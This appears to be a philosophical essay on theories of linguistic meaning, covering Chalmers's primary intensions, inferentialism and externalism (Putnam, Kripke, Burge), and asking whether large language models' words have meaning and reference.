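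Chalmers suggests that a scientific explanation of primary intensions might begin with a speaker's idealised dispositions to judge. But the idealisation concerns how the speaker *ought* to judge, and a description of the dispositions already mentions the contents of the speaker's thoughts. He says that no adequate explanation of this kind is available. He thinks primary intensions ultimately depend on a thinker's functional organisation together with conscious experience. If so, two systems that respond to cases in the same way might still mean different things by their words, if they differed in functional organisation or conscious experience. His view therefore does not support the claim that a model's responses, without idealisation, fix what its words mean.

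Chalmers also reverses Carnap's order of explanation. Carnap defined analytic truth in terms of intensions, whereas Chalmers defines intensions in terms of the a priori. This makes the idealisation possible, but it leaves him without an answer to readers who share Quine's doubt that any sentence is immune to revision. He suggests that these readers instead ask whether someone who accepted D for the sake of argument should rationally conclude that S, and leave open whether the conclusion is a priori.

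### Meaning without a definition

The word "knowledge" suggests that speakers can sort cases without being able to state a definition that they are applying. Many philosophers defined knowledge as justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. In one well-known case of the same type, a woman looks at a clock that has stopped, and by luck it shows the right time. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, but most philosophers deny that she knows what time it is. Philosophers later proposed longer definitions, but further cases refuted those too.

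Chalmers points out that philosophers reject a definition because it gives the wrong result for a case, so they must be able to judge the case without the definition. The primary intension of "knowledge" is the function that such judgements reveal. "Justified true belief" approximates it but fails in the Gettier scenarios, much as "the clear, drinkable liquid in the oceans and lakes" approximates "water". A speaker *grasps* an intension, in Chalmers's sense, if they could work out its value at any scenario with enough reasoning. They don't have to carry out the reasoning or be able to state a rule.

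This allows Chalmers to accept Kripke's best-known argument about names and still keep something like Frege's senses. Most people who have heard of Kurt Gödel know him as the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt found the proof and that Gödel stole and published it. If that turned out to be true, our name "Gödel" would still refer to the thief, so it can't be equivalent to "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". Chalmers agrees, and points out that Kripke reaches this conclusion by considering a scenario as actual and judging what the name applies to in it. The name and the description therefore have different primary intensions, since in this scenario the name picks out Gödel and the description picks out Schmidt.

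A similar reply covers people who know very little. Someone may know only that Feynman and Gell-Mann are famous physicists. Given enough information about the world, they could still work out which man each name applies to by finding out whom other people call "Feynman" and whom they call "Gell-Mann". Their use of the names is *deferential*, since they mean by each name whatever the people they got it from mean by it.

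A sceptic might object that counterexamples can no longer refute the account, since every counterexample to a description becomes one more value of the function. This is partly right. Chalmers has made the existence of primary intensions independent of any particular theory about what they are like, so an opponent has to attack scrutability instead, by finding a case where a speaker had all the relevant information and reasoned well but still could not work out what their word applied to.

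Primary intensions also vary between people more than secondary ones do. When the astronomer Le Verrier introduced "Neptune", he used it for whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. Chalmers imagines that Le Verrier's wife knew only that Neptune was something in the sky that her husband was looking for. The name referred to the same planet for both of them and had the same secondary intension. But if it had turned out that nothing was disturbing Uranus, they might have drawn different conclusions about Neptune. So Chalmers assigns primary intensions to particular uses of a word, and allows that some words have no primary intension that all English speakers share.

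### What becomes of Frege's senses

Primary intensions can explain why "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is informative if they satisfy what Chalmers calls the Core Thesis, which says that a sentence is a priori if and only if its primary intension is true at every scenario. The result for names then takes only a few steps:

1. "a = b" is a priori if and only if it is true at every scenario (by the Core Thesis).
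2. "a = b" is true at a scenario if and only if "a" and "b" apply to the same thing there.
3. So "a = b" is a priori if and only if "a" and "b" have the same primary intension.

"Hesperus is Phosphorus" is not a priori, so the two names must refer to different things in some scenario, and the Jupiter scenario is an example. Chalmers replaces Frege's "informative" with "not a priori", and the two don't quite match. Frege thought a sum could be informative because it takes work to calculate, but for Chalmers "59 + 46" and "105" have the same primary intension.

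Chalmers keeps several of Frege's other claims with small changes. Every expression that has an extension has a primary intension. The primary intension of a sentence depends on the primary intensions of its parts and, if the sentence is about what might have been, on their secondary intensions too. A primary intension determines what a word applies to, but only together with the facts about the world. Like Frege, Chalmers allows that two people could attach different senses to the name "Aristotle".

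Chalmers gives up Frege's view that what a sentence expresses has a fixed truth value. "It is raining here now" has the same primary intension today as yesterday, but it may have been false yesterday and be true today. He also gives up Frege's rule that a word after "believes that" refers to its own sense. The primary intension of "I" picks out whoever is at the centre of a scenario, so if Chalmers said "John believes that I am British", the sentence would mean, under Frege's rule, that John believes that he himself is British.

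Some philosophers would reject the Core Thesis because they think there are too few possible worlds. Certain theists, for example, hold that God exists in every possible world but that nobody can prove this by reasoning alone. On their view, "no god exists" can't be ruled out a priori, yet it is true in no possible world. Chalmers thinks such views are mistaken, but he doesn't rely only on that, because he can also construct scenarios from the most detailed hypotheses that reasoning can't rule out, whether or not each has a corresponding possible world. This makes the thesis much easier to defend, but also closer to being true by definition.

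### Whether "water" could have meant steel

Chalmers gives the example of Steel Earth, where people use the word "water" for steel. If an intension records what a word refers to when somebody in the imagined world utters it, then the value of "water" at Steel Earth is steel. But then no sentence is true in every possible world. In some world, for example, the words "bachelors are unmarried" mean that horses are cows, and an utterance of them is false.

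To avoid this result, we have to say what about the word must stay the same across worlds. If only the spelling stays the same, the word can refer to anything. If the referent has to stay the same, "water" applies to H2O in every world, and its intension no longer differs from that of "H2O". Requiring the speaker's understanding of the word to stay the same gives better results, but it assumes the aspect of meaning that primary intensions were supposed to explain.

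Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker raised this problem in 1999 against an earlier version of the account. Chalmers reports that they recognised he did not intend to ask what people in other worlds mean by their words, but thought he still had to say what was held constant. He replies that the question doesn't arise, because he never considers the word as it occurs in another world. We use "water" as we actually use it, and reason from the hypothesis that D. We evaluate the epistemic properties the word already has for us, such as which conclusions about water we may draw from which information. He admits that his earlier book had not made the definition clear.

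The sentence "A sentence token exists" illustrates the difference (a token is a particular piece of speech or writing). Uttering it makes it true, so it is true in every world where somebody says it with its present meaning. But we know it from experience, not a priori, and its primary intension is false at a scenario with no speakers or writers. Comparing what people say in different worlds word by word cannot give that result.

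I take this to be an adequate answer to Steel Earth.

Chalmers's framework depends entirely on the notion of the a priori, though. Block and Stalnaker also objected that the framework can't explain what makes a sentence a priori, and Chalmers agrees. He says he never claimed it could, and that he defends the notion on other grounds. So the primary intension of "water" for a speaker doesn't explain why that speaker may conclude from XYZ in the seas that water is XYZ, but may not conclude that water is steel. Citing the intension only restates the pattern, and the metasemantic question is still open.

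Stephen Yablo (2002) found a case where the "turns out" wording causes trouble. As Chalmers reports it, Yablo argued that we can accept the conditional "if 'tail' means leg, then tails are legs". If so, someone who answers "turns out" questions will count "tails are legs" as true at a scenario where people use "tail" for legs, and the problem about Steel Earth returns. Chalmers replies that the rule of thumb and the definition give different answers in such cases, and that the definition's answer is the correct one. The primary intension of "tails are legs" is therefore not true at that scenario, however we would answer the "turns out" question.

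Chalmers gives another case in which what you should judge when you accept a scenario may differ from what is true at that scenario. If you accept for the sake of argument that someone has given you a drug that ruins your ability to add, you should probably suspend judgement about whether 57 + 46 is 103. But the sum is a priori, so it stays true at the scenario with the drug.

The description of a case should therefore leave out claims about what words mean, and the question should be about the thing rather than its label. "Would you call it 'water'?" prompts the respondent to think about labels, and Carnap's question to Karl about "Pferd" had the same form.

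Chalmers's reply works less well for deferential words. If a speaker uses "tail" to mean whatever everyone else means by it, then learning that everyone else means leg is relevant to what the speaker's word applies to. Chalmers accepts that we may need to find the word in the scenario and trace where the speaker got it to evaluate a deferential use, but he treats such uses as exceptions. A language model learned all its words from other people's writing, so its deferential uses might not be exceptions.

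### Whether speakers could settle every case

Brigandt argues against scrutability by denying that having a concept puts a person in a position to say how it applies in every scenario. His evidence comes from the history of the word "gene".

Geneticists in the 1920s identified genes by their effects. Roughly, they counted two different genes if a difference in a chromosome region led to a difference in the organism's traits. From the 1960s, molecular biologists identified genes by their structure, as stretches of DNA that code for a product. The two methods can give different totals for the same region. In one region, the achaete-scute complex, classical studies in the 1970s suggested five genes, and molecular biologists found four in the 1980s.

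Later discoveries made genes even harder to count. A single stretch of DNA can code for many proteins. In *trans-splicing*, a cell makes RNA copies of several separate stretches, which may lie on different chromosomes, and joins the copies to produce one protein. Someone could call each stretch a gene, although none codes for a protein alone, or call them all one gene scattered across the genome. According to Brigandt, biologists count differently depending on what they are trying to explain, and the same biologist may count differently on different occasions.

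Brigandt thinks a geneticist in 1925 could not have worked out the right answer from a complete description of the cell, because experience changes the connections between a scientist's concepts, and so changes what the scientist can conceive. Chalmers could reply that only ideal reflection counts, not what the geneticist would have managed in practice. He could add that if ideal reflection leaves the number of genes open, the primary intension is indeterminate at that scenario, which his definition allows.

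Both replies are consistent with the theory, but they make it hard to test, because when an actual speaker has no answer, we can always blame the speaker's reasoning or the vagueness of the word. And if the 1925 intension was indeterminate here, later biologists had to extend it for reasons that weren't already part of the word's meaning. Brigandt objects that the theory can't represent such a change as rational. He would include in a term's meaning the goal that scientists pursue in using it, and he recommends studying how use varies across a scientific community instead of consulting one philosopher's intuitions about cases.

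## Meaning as the part a term plays in thinking

Brigandt would add scientists' goals to a word's meaning, but other philosophers say that a word's meaning is its *cognitive role*, the part it plays in inference, recognition and guiding action. Verdicts about imagined cases are only a small part of that role. Someone who has the concept of water can also recognise water by sight, looks for it when thirsty, and expects a wet road to be slippery.

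### Frege's test

Under Frege's test, two sentences differ in sense if a rational person who understands both could accept one and doubt the other. Two terms differ in sense if swapping one for the other can change the sense of a sentence. "Hesperus" (the evening star) and "Phosphorus" (the morning star) differ in sense, since a careful stargazer who has never connected the two might accept "Hesperus is a planet" but doubt "Phosphorus is a planet."

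The test is entirely about what people accept and doubt, which suggests that sense has to do with how a term works in somebody's thinking. The way people reason also supports this. Suppose the stargazer believes that Hesperus is bright tonight and that Hesperus has no moons. She can conclude that something bright tonight has no moons. If she instead believes that Hesperus is bright tonight and that *Phosphorus* has no moons, she needs a further premise to reach that conclusion, that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Both pairs of beliefs are only about Venus, so the difference between the arguments can't come from what the terms refer to.

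Chalmers also points out that someone who thinks "I am in danger" will get out of the way, but someone who thinks only that a certain person is in danger, without realising that she is that person, may do nothing. He also discusses Kripke's story of Pierre, who hears in France that "Londres" is pretty. Pierre later moves to London and finds it ugly, without learning that "Londres" and "London" name the same city. He seems to believe both that London is pretty and that it isn't, yet he has made no mistake in reasoning. We can make sense of this if the two names play different roles in his thinking.

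Primary intensions also explain these cases. In some scenario, "Londres" names a beautiful faraway city and "London" names the grimy one where Pierre lives, so his beliefs are compatible. Chalmers uses the story to support his own account. To decide between cognitive role and primary intension, we need terms that share a primary intension but work differently in thought.

### Block, Brandom and Peacocke

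Philosophers call the modern forms of this view *conceptual role semantics* or *inferentialism*. The usual example is "and", which has three rules:

- from A and B, infer "A and B"
- from "A and B", infer A
- from "A and B", infer B

There is no object for "and" to name, and it is hard to see what somebody who reasoned in this way could be missing.

Ned Block applied the idea to science. As *Meaning without reference in large language models* retells his example, the equation F = ma connects force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them. Most of us couldn't say much more about what force ultimately is, but our thoughts about it still have meaning. According to Chalmers (2021), in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, Block, Hartry Field and Gilbert Harman all treat role and truth-conditions as two separate kinds of content and don't try to derive one from the other. On that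 view, Oscar and his twin could share a role for "water" even though their sentences have different truth-conditions.

Robert Brandom takes a more radical view, that language and thought have inferential content and no representational content. The relevant inferences are those a speaker *ought* to make. If you call a cloth scarlet, you are committed to its being red, whether or not you think of that. Brandom allows that an observation can lead to a judgement without any inference, and he rejects the view that denies this, which he calls "hyperinferentialism".

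In a 1992 book, Christopher Peacocke asked what a thinker has to do to possess a given concept. To possess the concept of conjunction, roughly, she must find the three inferences above *primitively compelling*, meaning that they strike her as correct, and not because she has derived them from something else she believes. Because this condition concerns why she accepts the inferences, a pupil who accepts all three on his teacher's authority would fail it, even though he would give the same answers as she does.

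### Equilateral and equiangular triangles

A triangle is equilateral if its sides are equal and equiangular if its angles are equal. We can prove in elementary geometry that these are the same triangles. The proof needs no observation, so "equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" have the same value at every scenario. They also have the same value at every world considered as a way things might have been. But a student who hasn't learned the theorem can measure the three sides with a ruler, accept that the triangle is equilateral, and still wonder whether it is equiangular, which she would check with a protractor.

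Whole sentences raise the same difficulty. "2 + 2 = 4" and "π is irrational" are both true in every scenario, so they have the same primary intension, even though small children know the first and mathematicians did not prove the second until the eighteenth century. Chalmers concedes that, measured by primary intensions, a complicated mathematical proof is as trivial as inferring B from A and "if A then B".

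His defender could say that the schoolgirl isn't rational in the relevant sense. An ideal reasoner would see every consequence immediately and could never accept "equilateral" while doubting "equiangular", so for such a reasoner Frege's test and primary intensions agree. But Frege counted even a sum as informative, and an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from a sum or a theorem. If we read the test as Frege did, the triangle example shows that sense is finer than primary intension.

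One way to repair the account is to give intensions structure. Chalmers suggests assigning an intension to each simple expression and treating the content of a sentence as the arrangement of these intensions, instead of the single function they combine to produce. A non-square rhombus is equilateral but not equiangular, so the two adjectives have different intensions. The structures ⟨equilateral, triangle⟩ and ⟨equiangular, triangle⟩ are therefore different, even though they pick out the same figures. "2 + 2 = 4" and "π is irrational" differ in content for the same reason.

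This can't help with words that have no parts. Suppose that an act is right if and only if it produces the most happiness, and that pure reasoning could establish this. Somebody then coins the single word "felicific" for acts that produce the most happiness. "Right" and "felicific" are both simple words and share a primary intension, but people who understand both still argue about whether right acts are felicific. In the lecture slides *Two-Dimensionalism and Inferentialism*, Chalmers says that his roles are too coarse for examples of this kind. He proposes to describe scenarios in a larger vocabulary that includes moral and mathematical terms, so that some scenario can contain an act that is right but not felicific. He would also use less idealised inferences, closer to the basic steps that lead from a description to a conclusion.

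Both changes would distinguish the two words. But to make them, we have to decide which connections belong to the meaning of "right" and which are discoveries about right acts, and that depends on the word's role. Constructing a finer intension takes more information about that role.

Chalmers makes a weaker claim than that sense and primary intension are identical. He says that, leaving aside differences that only deduction creates, the relations between two thoughts in a person's reasoning stay the same if we vary the thoughts' secondary intensions and keep their primary ones fixed, but change if we vary the primary intensions and keep the secondary ones fixed. That seems right for Pierre, the stargazer and the person in danger, and the claim does not cover the triangles.

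An actual profile is more sensitive here than a primary intension. If the schoolgirl is told that a triangle has three sides of 5 cm, she will say yes to "equilateral" and "I'm not sure" to "equiangular". Under Carnap's definition, the two terms therefore differ in meaning for her, but Chalmers's idealisation removes that difference. A geometer given the same description will say yes to both, and her answers won't show whether she still gets to "equiangular" by way of the theorem.

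### From a role to an intension

If role is finer than intension, a term's role may at least settle its intension. It does for "and". Peacocke's account can be combined with the rule that a concept stands for whatever makes the compelling inferences preserve truth, and for "and" this means checking four combinations of truth values.

| A | B | "A and B" must be | Because otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
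| true | true | true | inferring "A and B" from A and B would lead from truths to a falsehood |
| true | false | false | inferring B from "A and B" would |
| false | true | false | inferring A from "A and B" would |
| false | false | false | inferring either of them would |

Only one function fits, and it is the one logicians write in their truth-tables.

Some sets of inference rules don't fit any assignment of truth-values. In 1960 Arthur Prior invented such a set for a connective he called "tonk". From A you may infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B" you may infer B. Suppose A is true and B is false. If "A tonk B" is true, the second rule leads from a truth to a falsehood, and if it is false, the first rule does. Anyone who used "tonk" could prove anything from anything. Chalmers replies that nobody could possess such a concept, because the inferences that make up a concept have to be a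 priori and the inference from any A to any B is not. In his slides he gives a different answer, that the rules for *applying* an expression fix its meaning and the rules for drawing conclusions from it follow. One of his examples is "Boche", an old slur that people applied to anyone German and from which they concluded that the person was cruel. If only the rule for applying it fixes its meaning, "Boche" is true of Germans, and the conclusion about cruelty is a prejudice rather than part of the meaning.

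Most words raise a harder problem, because they are about things outside the thinker, and an inference only takes her from one thought to another. Suppose she believes that Rex, a dog, barks and that Tom, a cat, doesn't. We could interpret her differently, so that "Rex" names the cat, "Tom" names the dog, and "barks" is true of the cat alone. Both beliefs are still true, and the same inferences are valid. If we extend the swap to her whole vocabulary, nothing in her reasoning counts against it. Chalmers gives this kind of swap as one reason to think that inference alone can't determine all content.

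### Which inferences count

One view is that a word's meaning includes its whole role in thinking. This leads to the problem of *holism*. If Karl thinks that dogs make good guards and Anna doesn't, they reason differently with "dog" and so mean different things by it. No two people agree about everything to do with dogs, so on this view no two people share the concept. They couldn't disagree about dogs either, since each would be talking about something slightly different, and Karl couldn't change his mind about guard dogs without losing the concept he had before.

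Even if Karl's and Anna's concepts only need to be similar, we have to match his connections with hers to compare the concepts' roles. His "dog" leads to "guard" and "bark", and hers might too, but the roles of "guard" and "bark" also differ between the two of them. We therefore need either some concepts that they share exactly or another way of matching the two networks.

The alternative is to count only some inferences toward a term's meaning. Chalmers compares the inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" with the one from "bachelor" to "untidy". The two clearly differ, and he would count only a priori inferences, like the first. Followers of Quine object that no line separates a priori inferences from the rest, but Chalmers thinks Quine's arguments fail.

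What worries him more is a circle. Whether an inference is a priori plausibly depends on what the words in it mean. If so, we can't explain what they mean by saying which inferences involving them are a priori. Brandom thinks there can be facts about what people ought to infer that don't depend on prior facts about content, but Chalmers isn't sure that he understands how. He looks instead for psychological marks of the inferences that matter, which would let us pick them out without first knowing what anything means, and finds three candidates:

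- The thinker finds the inference primitively compelling, in Peacocke's sense, where this describes her psychology and not what she is entitled to think.
- She would never give it up.
- It *feels* a priori to her.

None of the three is reliable. A person might find it primitively compelling that unsupported things fall, and never give up that belief whatever happened, even though it is a fact about the world that she learned from experience. Chalmers calls this the most serious objection to his approach and says he is "far from entirely confident" it can be met.

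Timothy Williamson objects that a person can understand a word without being disposed to make any of the inferences that supposedly constitute its meaning. Some logicians, for instance, reject standard rules for theoretical reasons but still seem to know what the words mean. Chalmers thinks that such logicians will still reason in the standard way when they aren't doing theory. He adds that he only needs the right dispositions to be *sufficient* for mastering a concept, even if there are other ways to master it. This protects him from Williamson's examples, but he still has to account for people who master a concept in some other way.

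### Perception and inference with different jobs

Chalmers suggests that work on these questions slowed down in the mid-1990s because philosophers had been looking for one account of all content. Accounts based on causal links between the mind and the world did well with perception and observational concepts but seemed hopeless for concepts like democracy or education. Accounts based on inference were more promising for democracy but allowed swaps like the one between Rex and Tom. Interest returned when several philosophers began to combine the two approaches. Robbie Williams, for example, starts from a theory of perception based on what perceptual systems evolved to do, and adds that our other concepts have whatever contents make our thinking most rational.

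Chalmers's own version also has two tiers. The lower tier is a fairly small stock of basic concepts, whose content doesn't depend wholly on inferences to other concepts. His candidates include logical and mathematical concepts and concepts of colour, space, time, consciousness, "I" and "now". All other concepts form the upper tier and get their content from inferences that link them, directly or in stages, to the basic ones. In his slides, he calls this *anchored* inferentialism, as opposed to *pure* inferentialism, on which inferential role determines all content.

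We find the primary intension of an upper-tier concept by collecting the a priori inferences that the thinker is disposed to make with it and looking for the function that makes all of them preserve truth at every scenario. Suppose Anna will infer "bachelor" from "unmarried man", and "unmarried" and "man" from "bachelor". The first inference preserves truth only if "bachelor" applies to every unmarried man in each scenario, and the other two only if it applies to nobody else. Together they fix its intension, provided that "unmarried" and "man" already have theirs. If Anna made only the inferences from "bachelor", its intension would be largely indeterminate, because any selection of unmarried men would fit.

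"Knowledge" has no such neat set of rules, so Chalmers allows inferences that further information can overturn. Simplified a little, his example goes like this:

1. If it isn't true, she doesn't know it.
2. If she doesn't believe it, she doesn't know it.
3. If it is true and she believes it with good reason, she knows it, *unless something else shows otherwise*.
4. If her belief rests on a falsehood, she doesn't know it.
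5. If she is right by luck, she doesn't know it, *unless something else shows otherwise*.

We go down the list until a rule gives a final verdict. If none does, the last provisional verdict stands. For example, rules 1 and 2 don't apply to the woman who reads the right time from a stopped clock, and under rule 3 she provisionally counts as knowing the time. But she is relying on the false belief that the clock is working, so the final verdict, under rule 4, is that she doesn't know it. Nobody has to take in a complete description of a world to reason this way, so the account is much more realistic than one that relies on ideal reflection. A short list will get some hard cases wrong, and Chalmers accepts that it gives only an approximate intension.

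The result is a middle position. The intension still specifies what a concept applies to, as it did for Carnap, but the thinker's inferences now explain why she has that intension. They can explain this because her basic concepts already connect her to the world. If her concept of a sound comes from hearing sounds, the swap between Rex and Tom fails because we can't reassign "barks".

The lower tier is the weak point, and Chalmers says he isn't sure what to say about it. His best guess is that some basic concepts get their content from their place in reasoning, as "and" does, and that others depend on *acquaintance*, a direct awareness of such things as colours and one's own experiences. He doubts that acquaintance can be explained in physical terms. Other philosophers would replace it with causal or evolutionary links. Which view is right matters a great deal if the thinker is a machine.

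### Octopuses and postage stamps

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meanings. They imagined an octopus that eavesdrops on two people's messages until it can join in and use "coconut" just as they do. If somebody then asks it to find a coconut, it doesn't know which object to look for. Knowing how the word relates to other words doesn't help, because it doesn't know what those words refer to either.

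Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply, in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, that the octopus example shows a lack of meaning only if reference determines meaning, which they think it doesn't. We understand "aphid-sized accordion" though there are none, and "perpetual motion machine" though there couldn't be any. Their best example is the postage stamp. We can imagine stamps made of glass, stamps bigger than a house for very large parcels, or stamps that intelligent ants make from pheromones. Nobody who knows the word has considered all of these beforehand. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that we count them as stamps because of the role the concept plays. You pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter, and someone delivers the letter. When credit cards were introduced, everyone knew at once that you could buy stamps with them.

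These examples count against treating meaning as extension, but they don't refute intensions. The ants' stamps are the kind of case that Carnap's linguist would put to Karl, and a believer in intensions would expect us to be able to say "yes, that would be a stamp". Piantadosi and Hill themselves say that having the right relationships between concepts lets you determine the reference. They add a good explanation of how we manage new cases.

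They then argue that a network could pick up such roles from text, because people's concepts shaped what they wrote and left traces in it, much as gravity leaves traces in the moon's movements. It isn't obvious in advance how much a learner can recover from such traces. In 1980 a group of physicists showed that a single series of measurements is sometimes enough to reconstruct the shape of a system that moves in several dimensions. AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, had no zinc ions in its training data, yet it often arranges a protein correctly around the place where the ion belongs. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study in which a language model trained on text recovered much of the geometry of colour, meaning which colours are close to which. In another study, a few examples of what words apply to were enough for models to line up their own network of relations with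 the real one.

The last two results are impressive, but they fit anchored inferentialism better than pure. The models had learned relations from text, then needed a few examples to connect them to the world. If relations were enough to fix which colour "red" stands for, the examples would have been unnecessary. Piantadosi and Hill could accept this, because they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not others. On their view, the octopus is like people who knew some things about water but had never heard of H2O. This is a fair reply to the claim that text-only systems have no meanings, but we use "coconut" mostly to refer to coconuts, and that is the part the octopus lacks.

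Holism is a more awkward problem for Piantadosi and Hill, because they offer no way to choose which relations count. They say that when a related word shifts in meaning even slightly, "postage stamp" shifts too. A model's network of relations differs from ours in countless places, so on this account none of its concepts is exactly the same as ours. Piantadosi and Hill therefore describe models as coming into closer alignment with people and having richer or poorer concepts. This is reasonable, but it requires some measure of alignment, and it doesn't settle whether a model that gives an odd verdict has a different concept or a false belief.

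The argument has become a standard position. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists it as one of three replies to sceptics about meaning in these systems, and points out that many human concepts, such as *justice*, *prime number* and *quark*, have no direct basis in perception either. In another of the replies, Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models refer to things because the people who wrote the training text did. In the third, Ellie Pavlick argues that thought experiments won't settle whether a model's internal representations have the right structure, and that researchers should study the representations. The three are compatible, and Chalmers's two tiers suggest how to combine them, with relations learned from text in the upper tier and something else in the lower. Many current models take images as well as text, and Piantadosi and Hill report that models trained on both match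 human judgements better than models trained on text alone. Whether image input can supply the lower tier depends on what perception contributes. A camera might be enough if perception contributes a causal link, but if it contributes conscious acquaintance with colours, a model could sort every photograph correctly and still lack that acquaintance.

Pavlick's advice also follows from Piantadosi and Hill's view. They hold that meaning depends on how a system's internal states relate to one another, so nobody can determine a system's meanings from its architecture, training data or training objective. Like a language model, a table of word counts can make "letter" a likely word after "stamp", but according to them the model also has a rich structure of internal states that causes its output. However, much of their evidence is that models succeed at tasks such as answering questions and continuing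 stories, which is only indirect evidence about the internal states.

Looking at the states directly is also difficult. As Schüle explains, a modern network represents each word as a long list of numbers that changes with the surrounding text, so "play" in "the children play" has a different representation from "play" in "theatrical play". An investigator has to decide which states belong to one concept before she can study how it relates to others. The model's answers don't settle this, because it can give the same answer when a term plays different roles. For example, a model will answer yes when asked whether a triangle with three equal sides is equiangular. It may have used something like the theorem, or it may treat "equilateral" and "equiangular" as the same word when they come before "triangle".

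## Meaning as a matter of history, community and intention

Carnap, Chalmers and the inferentialists all start from facts about the speaker, though they disagree about which ones matter to meaning. Externalists think this leaves out her surroundings, the history of her words and the community that uses them. If they are right, no profile of a single speaker could fix meaning, even one that included every answer she would give.

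### Putnam, Kripke and Burge

Putnam set his Twin Earth story in about 1750, when nobody on either planet could have told H2O from XYZ. A speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth would then have answered every question about "water" alike, yet the word applied to H2O for one and XYZ for the other. Putnam concluded that two traditional assumptions can't both be true:

- Knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state.
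- What a word means determines what it applies to.

The doubles are in the same psychological state, so the first assumption implies that they attach the same meaning to "water". The second then implies that the word should apply to the same stuff for both of them. Putnam kept the second assumption and gave up the first.

Mandelkern and Linzen think it is obviously wrong to say that "water" changed its meaning when chemists found its formula, because scientists *discovered* that water was H2O. This history alone doesn't refute Carnap's rival view that the chemists also made a decision about the word.

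Putnam also gives an everyday example. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech and know nothing about one that they don't also know about the other. If such a person points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false, so her word "beech" applies to beeches and not to elms. According to Putnam, this is because she defers to experts on trees.

Kripke gave a similar account of names. Somebody first gives a thing its name, perhaps at a baptism, and other people pick the name up from those who already use it. Later speakers refer to whatever was first given the name. So "Gödel" refers to Gödel even for someone whose only belief about him is true of Schmidt instead. In a simpler case from Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke, a student who has never heard of Peano, reads one sentence, which wrongly credits Peano with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats it,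 he says something false about Peano, although what he believes fits Gödel. Luke could also be wrong that people called the man "Peano" during his lifetime and still refer to him, since the name could have been invented later.

In 1979 Tyler Burge described a patient who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it. One day he tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so nobody can have it in the thigh, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and past, in a community where people use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments that includes the one in his thigh. There his remark is true. The word means something different when he says it, although he and his physical surroundings are the same and only other people's usage differs.

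### Deference as part of the profile

A two-dimensionalist such as Chalmers can accept all these verdicts. Burge's patient is disposed to judge that if doctors use "arthritis" only for joints, he doesn't have it in his thigh, and that if they use it more widely, he does. He has both dispositions in both communities, so his primary intension is the same in each, and the difference in extension comes from the community. Borrowed names such as "Gödel" and "Feynman" work in the same way, and the person who can't tell elms from beeches will count as elms whatever the experts turn out to call "elms". On this reply, deference is one more pattern in how a speaker would respond to cases.

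That seems a good answer to the charge that externalism leaves the individual speaker with no meaning of her own. But it doesn't restore the claim that a profile fixes what a word applies to. The patient's profile does so only once we add which community he lives in, and we would still have to find that out after collecting all his answers.

The meaning that remains is also rather thin. For our speaker, "elm" and "beech" differ only in that she would apply the first to whatever experts call "elm" and the second to whatever they call "beech". For a French speaker who is equally ignorant about trees, "orme" applies to whatever French experts call "orme". We would translate "orme" as "elm" without hesitation, yet the two words have different primary intensions, because in some scenarios English and French experts apply them to different trees.

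Deference has to stop somewhere. If everybody used "elm" for whatever the others used it for, the word would apply to nothing in particular, so at least a few people must be able to pick out elms without relying on the rest. A speaker who defers has a profile that points to other people's profiles, or to a chain of past uses, and these settle what she is talking about. Most of us can recognise water and dogs without help, but a text-only model may have no such ability.

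The reply also depends on identifying the word. To work out what "bat" applies to in a deferential use, we have to know whether the speaker picked up the word for the animal or the word for the sports equipment. Chalmers would trace where she got it. But then the history that Kripke described is part of how we evaluate her use, and her dispositions show only that we should consult it.

### Reference through training text

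Søgaard finds five positions in the debate. They differ on whether models have inferential or referential meaning, and on where any reference comes from.

| View | Bare network | Chatbot trained on feedback | Source of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No semantics | Neither | Neither | None |
| Inference only | Inferential | Inferential | None |
| World models | Both | Both | Structure inside the network that matches structure in the world |
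| Communicative chains | Both | Both | The history of the words |
| Feedback | Inferential | Both | People who correct the model's replies |

Piantadosi and Hill belong with "inference only". Søgaard would combine the world-model and chain views. He thinks internal structure is the more natural explanation for colour words, and communicative chains for names. As evidence for the role of internal structure, he notes that researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by aligning the word representations of two languages without training on any translations. He calls this "weak" referential semantics because it connects a model's representations to other representations and not directly to things.

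Mandelkern and Linzen belong with the chain view. They compare Luke with ants that happen to trace the shape of his sentence in sand. The ants' trail is not about Peano, and Luke's message is. Luke's knowledge can't explain the difference, since he has hardly any. What the ants lack is a place in a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to the man. Their argument about models then needs three premises:

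1. A word refers because of its history in a linguistic community, even if the person using it has few or false beliefs about the referent.
2. The words in a model's training text have such histories.
3. The model belongs to the community that produced the text.

The conclusion is that a model which outputs Luke's false sentence has produced a false sentence about Peano. Kripke's and Putnam's cases support the first premise, and few people would dispute the second. Mandelkern and Linzen say they have no decisive argument for the third. They support it by noting that models take part in conversation in ordinary ways, and by imagining Izzy, who is isolated at birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for sending and receiving text. If Izzy learned to converse, most of us would say that his words referred to things outside the chamber. But Izzy is human, so we readily assume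 that he means to talk as others do, which is what people doubt about models.

To refer to someone with "Peano", Luke plausibly has to intend the name to refer to whoever it refers to in his community. It is less plausible that he has to succeed in referring to whoever proved incompleteness, which he intends in one sense because he hopes to speak truly, but fails to do. The intention to follow the community would have to be implicit, since small children use names successfully without being able to think about reference or communities. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have even this implicit intention.

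In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that models have no mental states, at least not in the sense in which we do, and argues that successful reference doesn't require any intention that depends on such states. If he is right, a model can inherit reference from its training text, provided that training preserves the connection between a word and its referent. He makes the case first for proper names and then for "paradigm terms", roughly words such as "water" whose reference depends on sample cases. His conclusion covers what the words refer to, but not what the model itself might be referring to.

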